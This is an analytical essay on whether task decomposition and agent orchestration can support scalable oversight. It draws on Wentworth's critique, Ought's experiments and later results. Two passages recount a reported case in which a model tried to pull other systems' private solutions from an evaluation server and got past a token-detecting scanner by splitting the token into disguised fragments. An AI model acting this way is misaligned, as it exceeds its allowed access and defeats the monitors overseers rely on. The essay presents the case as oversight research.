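The original method may never have been likely to work. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued this in 2022, in what he described as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions. He argued that experience with companies already shows how badly people split up intellectual work. Most employees sincerely try to help, but they are hard to coordinate, and people who know only their own part of a project often lack something they need.

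One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together. The owner knows what the contract is for, and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects that a business owner who also knew the law would write a much better contract than the two of them together. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this kind of problem, but he sees no good general solution.

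Wentworth also pointed to an experiment that Ought ran in late 2018. Programmers worked on a problem for ten minutes each, then passed it to someone who had not seen the earlier work. They solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. A participant told him that people spent much of their time catching up, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem.

He sees another risk in a large tree of workers. One worker may ignore the question and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Workers at each level have to choose what to pass on, and persuasive messages are more likely to reach the top, true or not. This could happen even if everyone is honest.

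Other researchers made several replies:

- **Ten minutes was too short.** One had predicted the poor result in advance, because explaining a hard problem to the next person could take longer than that. He was more hopeful about turns of 30 minutes.
- **Copies of a model share goals.** Economic theory blames much of the inefficiency in organisations on people having different interests. Wentworth answered that even startups of about 20 people who get on well have trouble coordinating, because they still have to work out who knows what and which work was useful.
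- **Copies can all learn the same procedure.** Developers would need to design a careful way of working only once, whereas a company has to teach it to every employee. Wentworth accepted this point but thought that, if it was so important, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it with people.
- **Companies do achieve more by dividing work.** Wentworth agreed that 100 people can outperform one. He doubted that they could do so if no individual was allowed to do a large part of the thinking.

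The agent teams of 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence for Wentworth's argument that shared goals don't solve the problem of sharing information. The agents have no careers to protect, yet they still misread each other's messages, and SwarmBench's grader consistently scored orchestrators lowest on combining results. But Carlini's 16 agents produced a working compiler, largely because they could run tests to find out when a piece was wrong. Wentworth had also said he would be much more optimistic about a group of copies that could run experiments.

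Oversight is harder because a person has to judge the pieces as well as combine them. In another of Ought's experiments, each person judged one step of an argument about a review without seeing the review or the other steps. They caught some bad arguments by spotting implausible steps, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though the arguments had at most five steps.

Xu and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the kind of question. GPT-5-mini split each difficult question into about nine subtasks on average, and people answered those it was unsure about. The model then combined the answers. Accuracy changed as follows:

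| Kind of question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages | +25 points |
| Very hard academic questions | +18 points |
| Finding facts by searching | +10 points |
| Detecting deception, on three sets of questions | No change |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 points |

The individual figures are uncertain because all eight sets together had only 122 test questions. The reason for the failure on deception is more informative. When an AI in a conversation gave gardening advice, the model wrote subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people never got to judge that. The researchers suggest trying a better prompt, which might fix this, but people would still have to notice that the question was missing.

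Sometimes no single piece looks wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server used to evaluate them. A scanner blocked the attempt when it detected an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner did not detect the complete token. OpenAI concluded that monitoring individual actions was no longer enough and built a monitor that reviews the whole run.

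Limits like these hurt the oversight use more than the performance use. A company can profit from orchestration that helps only with web searches and large coding projects, and use a single agent for everything else. A general method of oversight also has to work on tasks that don't split easily, because a dangerous mistake may occur in one of them. Wentworth similarly argues that a plan to solve alignment through task decomposition could fail because of one subproblem that people can't split.

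Splitting a task might still help if the pieces were merely easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how far this is true of alignment research. But these limits don't explain why people leave unchecked so many pieces they could judge, such as a list of board members or a figure from a quotation.

### Why splitting returned when models chose the split

Christiano argued that a safe training method also has to be competitive, because otherwise developers will face pressure to use an unsafe one. Methods that split tasks in a fixed or isolated way are often not competitive. Anthropic's model was less accurate when it answered subquestions in separate contexts than when it used ordinary chain of thought, and the designs that split the question did worse than a single agent in Tran and Kiela's tests. These losses, of about three to four points, are about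 as large as the gain from Moonshot AI's swarm over a single agent that could manage its context.

Ought's hand-written programs did better than a simpler baseline, though this was partly because models of the time struggled with long papers. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a trade-off between writing the list of subtasks by hand and letting a model help choose them. Developers who write the list themselves can use a process they know works and add checks for mistakes that models often make, but they have to use much the same list for every input. Letting a model help may make the system more flexible.

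Orchestration has this flexibility. An orchestrator can give four subagents one document each for the council's question, then use a different plan for a question about chip prices. It can also search in parallel and use several context windows. When developers train the orchestrator on final results, as Moonshot AI did, the training also improves its choice of subtasks. Developers then no longer have to choose between end-to-end training and task decomposition, although in Moonshot AI's version the subagents stay frozen.

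Hand-made rules are still used and can help, as when researchers told GPT-5.2 how to divide problems in a recursive system. The larger change is that a model now usually applies them to each new task.

Competition explains why models took over splitting tasks, but not why people stopped checking the subtasks. A person can check a model's subtasks just as they can check a developer's. Most companies could let users correct the subtasks, as Elicit does, though this step would make users wait, and they might approve the subtasks without reading them.

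Kimi K3's results when working alone suggest that better models may also make the performance use less common. Running subagents in parallel may still save time, however.

### Whether there was a decline at all

All these explanations assume that task decomposition was once an established method of oversight. In a talk published as *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes the proposals for scalable oversight as ideas, and says researchers don't really know how well they work. On this view, the oversight use never spread far enough to decline. The cases mostly support him, since only the book summariser used people's judgements of the pieces to train a model, and OpenAI had no plans to release it. If companies never relied on splitting tasks for oversight, they didn't need to decide against it. The main question is then why a promising method stayed in research, and its technical limits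 become a more important part of the answer.

Another objection is that orchestration came from elsewhere, such as distributed computing. Zhou, Li and colleagues come closest to this view, since they trace map-reduce with language models to a software library. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* mentions a system that follows the traditional software project stages of design, coding, review and testing. Anthropic modelled Research on skilled human researchers.

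Xu and colleagues, however, discuss iterated amplification, the book summariser and newer methods for improving performance as parts of one line of research. None of this establishes who borrowed from whom. But orchestration seems likely to have grown mainly out of computing and ordinary teamwork. If so, engineers did not remove people from a method of oversight, because their version of decomposition had never depended on people checking the pieces.

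A more hopeful objection is that splitting work for performance still helps oversight. Korbak and colleagues make this kind of argument about chain of thought, which developers can monitor as long as it remains informative. The argument may also hold for agent teams, though this is an inference. A subagent in a separate context has to rely on the instructions it receives, so those instructions are likely to reveal at least part of the orchestrator's goal. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a similar benefit when they separated a model's reasoning steps.

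The case of the hidden access token is evidence that readable records can help even when nobody designed the work to be checked in pieces. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the model wrote, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. Anyone who read those comments could have understood what it was doing without piecing the token back together.
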